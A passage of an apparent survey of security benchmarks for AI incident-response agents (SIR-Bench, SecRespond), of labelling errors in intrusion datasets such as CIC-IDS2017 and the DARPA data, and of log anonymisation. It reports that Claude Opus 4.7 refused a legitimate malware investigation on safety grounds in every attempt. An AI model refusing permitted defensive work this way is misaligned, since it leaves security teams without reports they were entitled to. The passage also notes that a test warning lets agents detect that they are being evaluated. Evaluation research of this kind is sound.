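F = 10 × D × R / (9 × D + R)

This gives 0.75 for their agent, but they report 0.942. The printed formula actually puts the extra weight on rejection. An agent that caught every attack but rejected only half of the false alarms would score 0.53, while one that missed half of the attacks but rejected every false alarm would score 0.91. Swapping D and R in the denominator gives 0.941 for the agent, close to the published score, and 0.86 for the analysts, which matches theirs exactly. So the team probably calculated the score roughly as intended but misprinted the formula. Even the corrected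 formula doesn't reproduce every category score. For brute force, it gives 0.934, but the paper reports 0.958.

Reusing the formula as printed would give a misleading ranking, with the agent (0.75) slightly behind the analysts (0.76), although the published scores put the agent well ahead.

Until AWS corrects the tables, the overall figures for depth are too unreliable to quote, and so is the claim that the agent rejects false alarms as well as analysts do. The errors don't affect the detection rate or discredit the method of replaying incidents.

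The agent may have reported so few findings in the malicious-file cases because CloudTrail records requests to the cloud account but not what happens inside a server, where such a file runs. This explains the 18% coverage less well, because the engineers were supposed to have removed from the answer key any findings that the logs couldn't support. Either some of those findings remained or the agent missed evidence that was in the logs.

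### One agent, and no public copy

AWS built the benchmark and tested only its own agent on it, so there is nothing to compare the results with. A simple program, or a general-purpose model with the same tools, might have detected nearly as many attacks. AWS also sells an AI agent that investigates incidents using CloudTrail and three other AWS services. The tested agent used the same four sources, but Begimher and colleagues don't say whether it is the commercial product.

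As of April 2026, they planned to release the test cases, the labels and the replay framework, but gave no date. No public copy seems to have appeared since, so outsiders can't test another agent on the same cases or check which of the conflicting figures are right.

### SecRespond: ten hosts attacked to order

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has far fewer incidents but requires more work on each. Most of the team works at Alibaba, and the rest at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The agent gets a read-only copy of the disk of a compromised cloud server, along with security alerts, scans for known vulnerabilities and checks for unsafe settings. It has to reconstruct the intrusion, report on the server's weaknesses and write a plan for repairing the damage. It does no triage, because every server has been attacked.

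The team chose the ten scenarios to resemble actual incidents, based on an analysis of the alerts, vulnerabilities and settings of 372 compromised cloud hosts. They don't publish a breakdown of the 372, so readers can't judge how close the resemblance is. In all eight Linux scenarios, the intruder uses the server to mine cryptocurrency. That may well be typical of attacks on rented servers, but it would be a narrow sample for a company worried about espionage or extortion.

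Each host goes through twelve stages of construction:

1. The team writes a blueprint that sets out the attack and the skills it should test.
2. They write the attack scripts.
3. They choose a victim machine.
4. They install its software.
5. They check that it is ready.
6. They save a clean copy of the disk.
7. They set up the attacking machine.
8. They run the attack over a network.
9. They verify that it worked.
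10. They collect the security product's alerts and scan results.
11. They validate the repairs.
12. They save the disk of the compromised machine.

Human experts review the blueprint, the scripts, the alerts and the finished host. The attacks must exploit publicly known flaws or unsafe settings, and they must arrive over the network. All traces must come from the attack itself, so nobody can plant a malicious file on the disk for the agent to find.

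Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions raise an alert. The rest change files and settings without raising one. The agent can start from the alerts, but it will miss most of the attack if it looks no further.

In the SSH-Miner scenario, the intruder guesses the administrator's password, installs a mining program, sets up three ways to keep it on the machine and clears the login records. The agent receives five alerts. All 23 models that Wang and colleagues tested found the mining program. Only eight found the intruder's addition to a file that runs whenever the administrator opens a command shell, so a repair based on any of the other 15 models' reports would have left that addition in place.

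### From 280 checkpoints to a score

Experts broke the ten incidents into 280 checkpoints, each covering one thing the agent should find or fix. Each host has 20 to 45 checkpoints. Every checkpoint also belongs to at least one of 52 skills, such as finding a malicious scheduled task, so the team can compare results across hosts.

Most checkpoints have separate scores for detection and planning. Detection is worth up to three points: one for finding the problem, one for citing evidence such as a file path or a log line, and one for correctly linking the problem to its cause. Planning is worth up to two: one for a correct repair and one for a complete repair, including a check that it worked. If the agent invents evidence, it gets no detection points on that checkpoint. If it recommends something that could destroy data or interrupt a service and doesn't warn of the risk, it gets no planning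 points.

The table gives the number of alerts and checkpoints for each host and the best scores any model achieved on it. The two best scores for a host often come from different models.

| Host | How the intruder got in | Alerts | Checkpoints | Best detection | Best planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH-Miner | Guessed administrator password | 5 | 23 | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Redis-RCE | Database open to the internet | 2 | 24 | 87.5% | 76.5% |
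| Docker-Escape | Control interface without a login | 3 | 24 | 92.1% | 86.0% |
| Jenkins-RCE | Build server's console without a login | 5 | 24 | 78.9% | 70.2% |
| Shiro-Fastjson | Default key in a Java component | 15 | 45 | 82.5% | 71.9% |
| Log4j-RCE | Well-known flaw in a logging component | 6 | 22 | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| Next.js-RCE | Flaw in a web framework | 6 | 37 | 93.1% | 70.2% |
| NPM-Worm | Malicious software package | 2 | 39 | 84.9% | 65.5% |
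| ASP.NET-ViewState | Key exposed in a backup file | 3 | 22 | 85.9% | 49.3% |
| RDP-Service-Abuse | Weak helpdesk password | 7 | 20 | 89.5% | 66.7% |

### What the 23 models could and couldn't do

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall results, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. The lowest scores were 52.4% for detection, by MiniMax M2.5, and 31.5% for planning, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model found and fixed everything on any host.

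Every model was better at detection than at planning. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, scoring 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning. Wang and colleagues found that the plans were more often incomplete than wrong. A plan would include stopping the malicious program and deleting its file, but omit replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the company's website still worked.

The models also tended to follow the alerts. They averaged 75.4% for detecting malicious files, programs and network addresses, which often set off alerts, and 58.8% for detecting the intruder's ways of keeping access. On RDP-Service-Abuse, almost every model found the disguised service the intruder had installed, but nearly all missed how the intruder had got in. Only two models proposed replacing the weak helpdesk password and tightening the permissions the intruder had exploited.

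An ordinary security scanner, which compares a disk with lists of known problems, did much worse than the agents at finding ways for an attacker to keep access (2.1%). On known software vulnerabilities, it scored 50.0%, higher than four of the 23 models. A company would presumably run both, since the scanner needs no language model.

Differences of a point or two between models mean little. The published checkpoint scores move in thirds of a point, as they would if three judges graded a single run, and an agent may well score differently on a second run. The instructions also had a large effect. When the team gave some agents a general investigation routine from a commercial incident-response product, GPT-5.4's planning score on SSH-Miner rose from 26% to 83%. The routine contained no answers, but it included templates for reports and repair plans. A template with a verification step for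 each repair would raise an agent's completeness score, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what a written plan should include. The routine didn't always help. GLM-5.1's detection score on Shiro-Fastjson fell by 12 points.

### The host that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate

Claude Opus 4.7's averages cover only nine hosts. They exclude NPM-Worm, which involves a self-spreading malicious program, because the model refused the task on safety grounds in every attempt and wrote no report. Wang and colleagues note the exclusion in a footnote.

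On the nine remaining hosts, the model still comes first, so its lead doesn't result from skipping a difficult case. But a SOC that had relied on it would have received no report on the tenth. Counting that host as zero lowers its scores to 71.1% for detection and 59.2% for planning, and drops it to eighth place for detection. The published scores estimate how well the model investigates when it doesn't refuse, while the lower scores estimate how much it would have helped across all ten incidents. As Hugging Face found in July, a refusal during an emergency can force a company to switch models.

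### Judges that are also contestants

Three language models graded the reports: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The final score is the average of their three grades. All three were also among the 23 models tested, so each graded its own reports as well as the others'.

Wang and colleagues checked the judges for favouritism and found that none was noticeably more lenient toward models from its own company. Any two judges gave identical scores on 72 to 75% of checkpoints. The GPT judge graded most strictly, and did so for all the models.

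The three judges could agree and still all make the same mistake, so a security expert also graded 60 of the 280 checkpoints, with ten agent runs for each, without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's and judges' scores differed by 0.15 points on average, and the weighted kappa was 0.94, which is very close agreement. The judges were slightly stricter.

This is better evidence than many benchmarks offer for their judges, but it comes from one expert, and nobody knows how far a second would have agreed. The team also reports that scores differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints. That figure is weaker than it sounds because one point is half of the planning scale.

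Under the judging instructions, detection and planning scores should not be combined into a single total, and the *SecRespond* download page has the same rule. The paper still combines them to give Claude Opus 4.7 an overall score of 72.4%. The separate scores are more useful because they are far apart for some models.

### What "real" means in each paper

Both papers describe their material as real, but they mean different things.

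| | SIR-Bench | SecRespond |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Patterns from AWS's incident records | New scenarios, chosen to resemble 372 compromised hosts |
| Attack | Replay of a pattern, or a model-written variation on it | The team's own scripts, using publicly known weaknesses |
| Evidence | Cloud logs from the replay | Disk of the attacked host, with alerts and scan results |
| Harmless cases | Generated for the test | None |

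The SIR-Bench cases closest to the source records follow real events, in which an intruder did roughly the same things in roughly the same kind of account. Cases further from their source follow real events less closely. A variation may use a technique that the original intruder never used, and a case converted from a false alarm never had a real intruder.

The SecRespond team broke into working servers over a network, so the computers, weaknesses and attacks are real in that sense, but none of the ten hosts reproduces a particular incident. Wang and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they set up, compromised and copied each host themselves. The 372 real hosts influenced the choice of scenarios but supplied none of the evidence. Under a strict definition, SecRespond is only modelled on incidents, whereas SIR-Bench is derived from them.

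It is less clear whether SecRespond's alerts are real product output. According to the paper, the team collected them from the security product after each attack. However, the download page labels them synthetic, and their folders have "mock" in the name. "Synthetic" may only mean that the attacks were staged, since the page also calls the disks synthetic. But if somebody wrote or edited the alerts by hand, they would be weaker evidence of what a working product reports during such an attack.

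The test environment also left its own traces. The instructions for the two Windows hosts include a warning to ignore access keys that carry a benchmark label, because they belong to the test platform and not to the intruder. Without this warning, an agent might reasonably report the keys as a way for the intruder to get back in, but the agent can also tell from the warning that it is being tested.

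SecRespond's disks, instructions and full checklists are all available to download, so anyone who doubts a checkpoint can look for the evidence on the disk. This openness is its great advantage, but it also means that future models may train on the answers.

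## Establishing and checking the ground truth

Researchers who checked the raw records behind datasets much older and more popular than SecRespond found thousands of wrong labels. A label is the answer key's entry for one record, such as "attack" or "harmless". Other teams had often been publishing scores based on those labels for years before anyone checked them.

### Four ways to label a record

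*Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) reports that some builders of staged datasets label them by hand or from a schedule of attacks, while those who record real networks normally rely on outside tools. If the accountancy firm had hired testers to stage the payroll theft, it could have labelled the records in at least four ways, each of which tends to produce different errors.

The testers' log is the most direct record of what they did, but it lists their actions rather than their effects. A command may have failed or started other programs that the testers never noticed. The logged times may also be slightly off, as they were in OpTC.

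Labelling traffic by time and address is quicker but produces errors. Labelling everything the clerk's laptop sent between 9.31 and 10.20 as an attack would include 49 minutes of her ordinary web browsing and leave the second laptop's traffic labelled harmless. The makers of the CIDDS-001 dataset used an even cruder rule. They labelled all traffic reaching an outside server on the two standard web ports as "unknown" or "suspicious", without knowing whether it belonged to an attack. Detectors trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, probably because they had learned little more than the port rule. *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) calls these scores abnormal.

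Analysts can take context into account, but they know only what they can learn from the logs and their colleagues. Dittrich, an experienced analyst, missed things on the Honeynet disk that his entrants found. Microsoft's customers supplied the labels in its GUIDE dataset, so the labels' accuracy depends on how carefully each customer investigated.

Finally, a script can start from something known to be malicious, such as the attachment, and label whatever it touched. But a process that runs for weeks touches almost everything. The file server's main process, for example, would connect the intruder to everyone who saved a file that day. Labels taken from an existing security product would omit any attacks it missed, so a new detector would lose points for catching them.

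*Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) found published datasets in which it was unclear how the makers had assigned the labels, or even where the labels were.

### True labels that the evidence can't support

A label can be false, meaning the event it describes never happened, or true but unsupportable, meaning the evidence given to the test-taker can't show it. If the firm's file server had kept its log for only a day, the testers' notes would still prove that the payroll folder was taken at 10.20, but an agent that searched every surviving log might find no trace of it. The agent should then answer that it can't tell whether anything was taken, but a scoring program would mark that answer wrong.

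CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a widely used set of network recordings, has one class labelled as password guessing against a file-transfer server and another labelled as a slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a web server with unfinished requests. According to *NetSentry* (2022), the traffic in both classes consists only of packets that open or reset a connection. The dataset's makers presumably ran the attack tools, but the recorded traffic contains no password guesses. A detector can still score well on these classes by learning to label connections that carry no data as attacks. *NetSentry* reports removing this traffic and replacing part of it with 4,050 newly recorded flows of real password guessing.

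The builder can correct a false label, but if a label is true and the evidence provided can't support it, the builder has to supply more evidence, drop the question or accept "can't tell" as an answer.

### CIC-IDS2017: labels from a timetable

The best-studied case is the predecessor of that dataset, CIC-IDS2017. *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* says that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity evaluated eleven earlier datasets and found most of them out of date and unreliable. To make a better one, the institute recorded five days of traffic in July 2017 on a test network with simulated users and scheduled attacks. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the recordings into about 2.8 million flows, each of which summarises one exchange between two machines, including its duration and the number and size of its packets.

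The dataset's makers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran from a listed attacker to a listed victim during that attack's time window, without checking whether it contained anything malicious. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read CICFlowMeter's source code, inspected the raw traffic by hand and found several faults.

The most common fault came from the way CICFlowMeter handled the end of a connection. Two computers close a connection by each sending a closing message, but the program ended the flow at the first one. The few remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset, or roughly 730,000 flows, and a fragment labelled "attack" usually contained only packets closing a connection. Some fragments also caused the program to reverse the direction of the next flow. The labelling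 rule depended on direction, so attack traffic could then be labelled harmless.

Many other flows labeled as attacks were connections in which the attacker never sent any data. In the botnet class, infected machines tried to contact their controller, which rejected two-thirds of the attempts. In the slow denial-of-service classes, the attack had apparently succeeded and the web server could no longer answer, so later connections were empty. Engelen and colleagues moved all these flows to a new category, "Attempted".

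They rebuilt the dataset with the repaired program and the new category, then trained and tested a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, on both the original and rebuilt datasets. For the tests, they counted attempted attacks as harmless.

| Class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
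| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Database injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slow denial of service (Slowhttptest) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy over all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was the same before and after because the affected classes are tiny compared with the harmless traffic, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem. The scores for database injection mean little, because the final test set contained only three of its flows.

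The published number of attempted flows, 447,362, is probably a mistake. It exactly equals the drop in harmless flows when the team repaired the program, before it created the new category. When the team introduced the category, a total of 9,103 flows left the attack classes. This removed only about 2% of all attack flows at that stage, but 67% of the botnet flows and 96% of the cross-site scripting flows.

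Engelen and colleagues take the higher scores as support for the new labels. This is fairly weak evidence, because the new rule depends on whether the attacker sent any data, and a classifier given packet sizes can easily learn that rule. Their study of what the classifier relied on is more convincing. In the original data, the classifier recognised botnet traffic by its reset packets, a sign of failed connections. After the correction, it recognised the Slowhttptest attack by the time between packets, as a human analyst would.

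Relabelling could not fix one fault in the largest attack class, DoS Hulk. The dataset's makers had used an outdated tool that asked the server to close connections it was supposed to hold open. This made the attack ineffective, and Engelen and colleagues don't believe the class can be used as intended.

Whether a botnet flow without data should count as harmless depends on the system being tested. Engelen and colleagues had in mind a detector that judges each flow separately, and a single rejected connection gives such a detector almost no evidence. An AI agent with access to the full log could see the same machine repeatedly trying to reach the same controller, which would be good evidence of an infection. An agent benchmark that reused the corrected labels and treated "Attempted" as harmless would penalize the agent for correctly reporting that infection.

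### The port scan nobody had labelled

An answer key can also be missing attacks, which correcting its false alarms won't fix. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) found attacks that the dataset's makers had carried out but not labelled correctly. They also found duplicated packets and packets stored in the wrong order.

*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) reports that Lanvin and colleagues' version contains 64,185 flows from a port scan on the Thursday, while the original version and the one by Engelen and colleagues contain none. Pekar and Jozsa rebuilt the flows with different software and found 63,957 from the scan, which supports the correction. They also removed about 2.6 million duplicate packets, or 4.6% of the total, from the five days of recordings.

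The missing scan could ruin a good detector's score. For Thursday, Engelen and colleagues' version has 222 attack flows, while Lanvin and colleagues' later version has 64,407. A detector that flagged exactly those 64,407 flows would have perfect precision on the later version. On the earlier one, only about 222 of its alarms would count as correct, for a precision of 0.3%.

It is less clear how much the errors have distorted published results. Lanvin and colleagues report significant differences in performance for detectors trained on labelled examples. Pekar and Jozsa trained a random forest on each of five versions of the dataset and got high scores on all of them. But they tested each model on the version it was trained on, so it could learn the errors in training and be marked correct for repeating them in the test. They warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data.

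Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the work to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) and found errors in the dataset's attack execution, flow statistics, documentation and labels. They rebuilt the data and published their labelling rules. In *CNS2022 Code* (2022), they tell users to delete one of the original recordings because it contains the previous day's traffic and would produce duplicates. The code also includes separate scripts that measure the effect of the labelling errors alone, so users can tell whether a score changed because of better labels or better flows.

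### Different labels for the same traffic

Similar faults turn up in other datasets. In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) presents an examination of seven well-known network datasets, first published in 2024 with Engelen and others. He defined six warning signs of bad design and found dubious practices in every dataset. The warning signs include wrong labels, unclear ground truth, attacks with too little variety, and features that give away the answer for reasons unrelated to the attack. He also reviewed 38 research papers that used the datasets, mostly from leading conferences, and found that the researchers had rarely examined the raw traffic.

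One of Flood's case studies shows how labels can mislead even if each of them is true. A research team had proposed a way of training a detector to recognise a new kind of attack from only 100 examples. It tested the method on the UNSW-NB15 dataset by holding back one attack class at a time and treating it as new. Flood found that the classes overlapped heavily. The three most common combinations of packet counts in the class "Exploits" also accounted for 40% of the classes "Shellcode" and "Reconnaissance", and many of these flows seemed to be essentially the same. The dataset's makers may well have used different tools for each class, but the recorded traffic often doesn't reveal which, so the "new" attack was partly one the detector had already seen under another label.

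Flood repeated the experiment for "Exploits". On the original data, the proposed method was 88.0% accurate and ordinary training was 84.8% accurate. After he removed the overlapping records and some suspiciously informative features, the method fell to 83.5% and ordinary training to 84.4%. The method had lost its advantage, but the remaining difference is too small to show that it is worse.

### DARPA's attack reports and millions of events

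The closest older data for testing an AI agent that investigates whole incidents come from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme and from OpTC, the DARPA dataset behind part of AuditBench. In the Transparent Computing exercises, a red team carried out multi-stage attacks on a test network while scripts produced ordinary activity. Several systems recorded which other programs each program started, which files it read and which addresses it contacted. Researchers turn these records into a provenance graph, in which each program, file or connection is a node and each interaction is a link.

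*ORCHID* (2024) points out that DARPA supplied written descriptions of the attacks but didn't label the events. Each research group had to turn a description, such as an attacker opening a malicious attachment and installing a program, into labels on a very large graph. One recording from the third exercise, called CADETS, contains 658,429 distinct nodes and 9.7 million links in the version that Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues prepared for *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026). The groups had to decide whether to label only the malicious program or also every file it read and the web server it came through.

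For CADETS, the label list that came with the ThreaTrace detector marks 12,852 nodes as malicious, while the list made for Orthrus, a 2025 detector, marks 46.

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) calls the Orthrus labels the most comprehensive available for these datasets, but even they leave out entire attacks. The paper compares them with DARPA's reports and with REAPr, an independent set of labels, and finds several documented attacks missing, including a phishing email in a recording called THEIA. It adds the missing attacks and argues that the additions are sound partly because several detectors had flagged many of the added nodes. That agreement is much weaker evidence than the match with DARPA's reports, since detectors look for unusual activity and can all flag the same harmless but unusual activity by mistake.

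Guerra and colleagues point out that the labels for the third exercise can identify a program that took part in an attack without showing when it became malicious. A web server might have run normally for days before the intruder took it over, and an agent that called this earlier activity harmless would be correct.

### One set of alarms, four scores

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured how these choices affect a score. They scored the same 994 alarms, which ThreaTrace had raised on CADETS, against both lists under two rules. The strict rule counts an alarm as correct only if the list contains that exact node. The other rule, neighbourhood credit, credits detections within two links of a malicious node and ignores false alarms that close to one.

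| Label list | Malicious nodes | Precision, strict rule | Precision, neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 12,852 | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Orthrus | 46 | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

With neighbourhood credit, switching from ThreaTrace's labels to Orthrus's lowers precision from 93.8% to 3.7%. Under the strict rule, the same switch raises it slightly. The 93.8% is also easy to misread, because its denominator is 13,690 although the detector raised only 994 alarms. The rule credits labelled nodes that the detector never flagged. Only seven of the 994 alarms were for nodes that ThreaTrace had labelled.

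Under strict scoring, the detector's 994 alarms did worse than chance on ThreaTrace's list but far better than chance on the Orthrus list. If it had picked 994 of the 357,173 nodes it examined at random, it would have hit about 36 of the 12,852 nodes on ThreaTrace's list, and it hit seven. On the Orthrus list it would have hit about 0.13 nodes by chance, and it hit nine, about 70 times as many. Moon and colleagues don't say which list is correct. The answer may depend on the purpose, since a SOC that wants a starting point for an investigation needs a much shorter list than one that has to clean up everything the intruder touched.

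The precision of another detector, MAGIC, also falls, from 94.4% with ThreaTrace's labels to less than 0.1% with those of Orthrus. A reader who compared two papers that used different labels would learn almost nothing about which detector was better.

Researchers tried in 2025 to make such comparisons fairer. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot and colleagues put eight detectors into one shared framework and found that a simple one, Velox, matched or beat more complex systems on many of the DARPA datasets. But a shared framework doesn't keep the test labels from influencing the detectors. Moon and colleagues inspected nine published programs and found that four, including Velox and Orthrus, used the test labels to choose a version or setting of the detector. When they retested setups of Velox and Orthrus in the shared framework without using the labels to make that choice, the scores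 fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking stayed the same.

Guerra and colleagues restricted their main comparison to recordings from the third exercise, which REAPr labels by one consistent method and whose recording errors an earlier audit had documented. They excluded the fifth exercise because they knew of no public audit of the labels others had used for it. Majorczyk and colleagues corrected and relabelled OpTC, but their labels apply to events and network flows, while those used by Guerra and colleagues apply to programs. OpTC also has no separate set of attacks for tuning a detector.

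Tests of AI investigators now use the same data. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) presents a language-model system that writes an account of an attack, and scores the system partly by the share of the attack's known traces it recovers. The labels for the attack's stages come from DARPA's official reports, so the system would get no credit for finding anything those reports omit.

### How projects check their labels

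Several projects have had a second person label the same cases, and SIR-Bench's engineers usually agreed on the triage decision. High agreement shows that the instructions are clear and that two people read the evidence the same way, but both could still be wrong if they are missing the same log.

Comparing the labels with a separate record can catch such shared mistakes. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* did so by going back to DARPA's reports. A builder can also check whether each label refers to something in the evidence. For ATLASv2, a set of recordings from Windows computers, Guerra and colleagues matched each of the 191 labelled attack programs to exactly one program in the data. This rules out labels that refer to nothing in the data, but it doesn't show that the programs were malicious. On CADETS, they excluded nodes affected by a known recording error from the scoring.

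Looking for duplicates is another easy way to check the labels. If two records are identical and only one is labeled "attack", no detector that sees just those records can get both right. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which still uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, removes such conflicting records along with exact duplicates. This leaves 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version, apparently because most of the port scan was the same few records repeated.

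Corrected re-releases let everyone benefit from a check, but they also increase the number of versions in use. Pekar and Jozsa compared five versions of CIC-IDS2017, two of them their own. Even before most of these appeared, researchers had been dropping or merging classes as they saw fit. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in papers that used the dataset and found that researchers had tested on different interpretations of it. A score on "CIC-IDS2017" therefore means little unless the paper identifies the version. Newcomers also need to know about the corrections. One public catalogue, fkie-cad's *cic ids2017*, helps by listing the critiques from 2021 and 2022 next to the paper that introduced the dataset.

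The corrections need checking too. In August 2023, Lanvin posted an error report, *Fixes for labelling scripts* (mlanvin, 2023), about the corrected labelling scripts that Engelen had published on GitHub. The scripts deleted every flow with an empty value before they assigned labels. A single-packet flow has no interval between packets, so its interval value is legitimately empty, and port scans produce many such flows. As a result, almost half of the port-scan flows never received their label.

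Lanvin also reported that packets stored in the wrong order could swap the attacker and the victim in a flow, and proposed labelling flows in both directions. Engelen confirmed the problem but preferred to repair it in the program that builds the flows, because he feared that reversed attack flows would still confuse a classifier if only the labels were changed. Lanvin replied that this repair would fail for some port scans, in which the attacker deliberately begins with a packet that normally comes second. The discussion stopped before they agreed, but users of the scripts can read both arguments and decide which labels to trust.

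## Removing sensitive information without losing the evidence

Even a correct answer key is useless if the builder removes the evidence behind it before releasing the data. Builders usually have to remove something, because the records of a real intrusion can harm the people and organisations in them. Suppose the payroll clerk's laptop recorded this line during the theft (the line is invented, like the firm):

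`10:05:12 PAYROLL-07 user=a.moreno connect FILES-02/HarlowDental password=Spring26! server=v3.1`

It exposes the clerk's name and password, and the name of one of the firm's clients. An outsider could learn from the machine names which computer handles payroll and which stores files. The version number may reveal a weakness that the firm hasn't fixed or told anyone about.

The firm could redact the sensitive parts of the line, or replace each name with its own pseudonym throughout the records. It could also leave the line unchanged and restrict who may see it, or replay the theft in a laboratory and release the new records instead.

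| Option | What the line becomes | What survives | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | `10:05:12 [...] user=[...] connect [...] password=[...] server=[...]` | Somebody connected to something at 10.05 | Whose account it was, and any link to the other logs |
| Consistent pseudonyms | `10:05:12 HOST-07 user=USER-12 connect HOST-31/ORG-04 password=CRED-09 server=[...]` | The same account, laptop and server are recognisable in every log | That the laptop belongs to payroll, that the password was easy to guess, and the server's version |
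| Restricted access | Unchanged | Everything | Nothing, but outsiders can't check the work |
| Replay | `14:32:40 LAB-PC1 user=test1 connect LAB-FS/Sample password=lab-only server=v3.1` | The intruder's steps, in the software's own log format | The clerk's habits and the rest of the firm's activity |

The main clue was that the clerk's account had never used that server before, and redaction removes it. Replacing the account name with a pseudonym, such as USER-12, keeps the clue as long as the release includes enough earlier sign-ins to show what was normal for that account. Replaying the intrusion in a laboratory, as AWS did for SIR-Bench, reproduces the clue only if the builder also gives the laboratory account a sign-in history.

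Consistent pseudonyms therefore look like the best compromise for a public release. But consistency also makes it easier to work out who USER-12 is, because each additional record about that account is another clue.

### Pseudonyms in network recordings

Pang, Allman and colleagues describe in *The Devil and Packet Trace Anonymization* (2006) how they prepared recordings of internal traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for public release. They wanted to prevent outsiders from learning what particular users had done, which machines ran which services, and how the laboratory defended itself. They deleted the contents of the packets but kept the headers, which hold addresses, sizes and similar details, and wrote a rule for handling each header field.

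Besides replacing internet addresses, Pang and colleagues scrambled the hardware addresses of network cards, including the half that identifies the manufacturer, because a rare make could identify a machine. They also replaced the clock readings in some packets with simple counters, because other researchers had recently shown that small clock errors can identify a computer. They admit that they would have released the readings if that discovery had come a year later.

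Each recording has a published companion file to make up for some of the losses. The file lists the pseudonyms of the internal subnets (sections of the network), marks damaged packets and gives the number of packets deleted outright, about 0.01% of the total.

Pang and colleagues then ran two analysis programs on the recordings before and after sanitization. One summarizes connections, and its output was the same apart from the addresses. The other infers each machine's operating system and still worked in all but one case, but it could no longer estimate how long a machine had been running. Both programs read only packet headers. The researchers concede that their recordings are useless for any analysis of packet contents, including work to develop some intrusion detection methods.

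One of the team's rules would cause particular trouble in an intrusion case. Scanners often try addresses in numerical order, which would reveal the order of the real addresses behind the pseudonyms. The team therefore gave each scanned machine a different pseudonym in the scanner's traffic from the one it had elsewhere. If an intruder scanned the network and then broke into one of the machines from another address, an investigator could not tell that the machine had been scanned earlier.

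Coull, Wright and colleagues (2007), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested how much protection such methods give. They tried to identify the busiest servers on three networks, including the one in the Berkeley release, using only anonymized records and public information. They identified 28% to 100% of the servers they targeted. Mail servers were easier to identify (66% to 100%) than web servers (29% to 50%). They also worked out the Berkeley laboratory's subnets, getting only one wrong.

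These percentages come from few machines. At Johns Hopkins University, for example, the team identified three of seven web servers and two of three mail servers. The team could not confirm its guesses about the Berkeley servers because it didn't have their true addresses. The study also left open whether ordinary users' computers are at similar risk. Still, nobody should have been able to identify any of the servers.

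Coull and colleagues considered several remedies and found that each makes the data less useful. A publisher could disguise the port numbers that indicate which service a connection uses, hide which organisation the recordings came from, or remove the machines with the most distinctive behaviour. An incident investigator could hardly accept the last remedy, because a machine may stand out as a result of being compromised.

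Publishers also had few ways to check their own anonymization. Coull, Wright and colleagues observed in *Taming the Devil* (2008) that few, if any, techniques existed for measuring how much privacy anonymized network data provide, and they proposed simulating an adversary to measure it.

### Logs from working organisations

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has published logs from its enterprise network with the identifiers replaced. Logs are harder to sanitize than packet headers because names can appear anywhere, including in file paths and error messages.

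The security company WitFoo, which has published 1.96 million events recorded at five organisations in July and August 2024, describes in unusual detail how it removes sensitive information. Its software keeps a register of about 157,000 sensitive values and their replacements. It replaces the values in known fields, then searches every record for the same values elsewhere. Language-recognition programs check a sample of 2,000 records for anything missed, and Anthropic's Claude checks 500 for subtler giveaways, such as an office location in a machine's name. Whatever they find goes into the register, and the process repeats until they find almost nothing new.

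This is much better than a single pass, but the samples are small. If a random sample of 500 records contained no leaks, the leak rate could still, based on that sample alone, be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 12,000 of the 1.96 million records. These checks are not enough to support WitFoo's statement that the dataset contains no personal information about anyone.

The pseudonyms also make different internet addresses look the same. WitFoo replaced about 80,500 public addresses with addresses from three reserved blocks, which together hold only 768, so each replacement stands for about 105 real addresses on average. An investigator who found the same replacement address in two organisations' logs could not conclude that the same attacker had visited both.

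WitFoo kept times, port numbers and event codes, so the data still shows the order of events. In April 2026 it released a dataset 50 times larger, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *WitFoo opens 100 million-record cyber attack dataset* (2026).

### GUIDE: a million incidents from Microsoft's customers

Microsoft's GUIDE covers far more organisations, with two weeks of records from 6,100 of them in one of Microsoft's regions. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) calls it the largest public collection of real security incidents.

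Each of the million incidents groups one or more related alerts, and each alert comes with pieces of evidence, such as an internet address, an email or an account. In total, there are 1.6 million alerts and over 13 million pieces of evidence. The alerts come from 9,100 detection rules and cover 441 ATT&CK techniques. Microsoft released both a training set (70% of the data) and a test set (30%).

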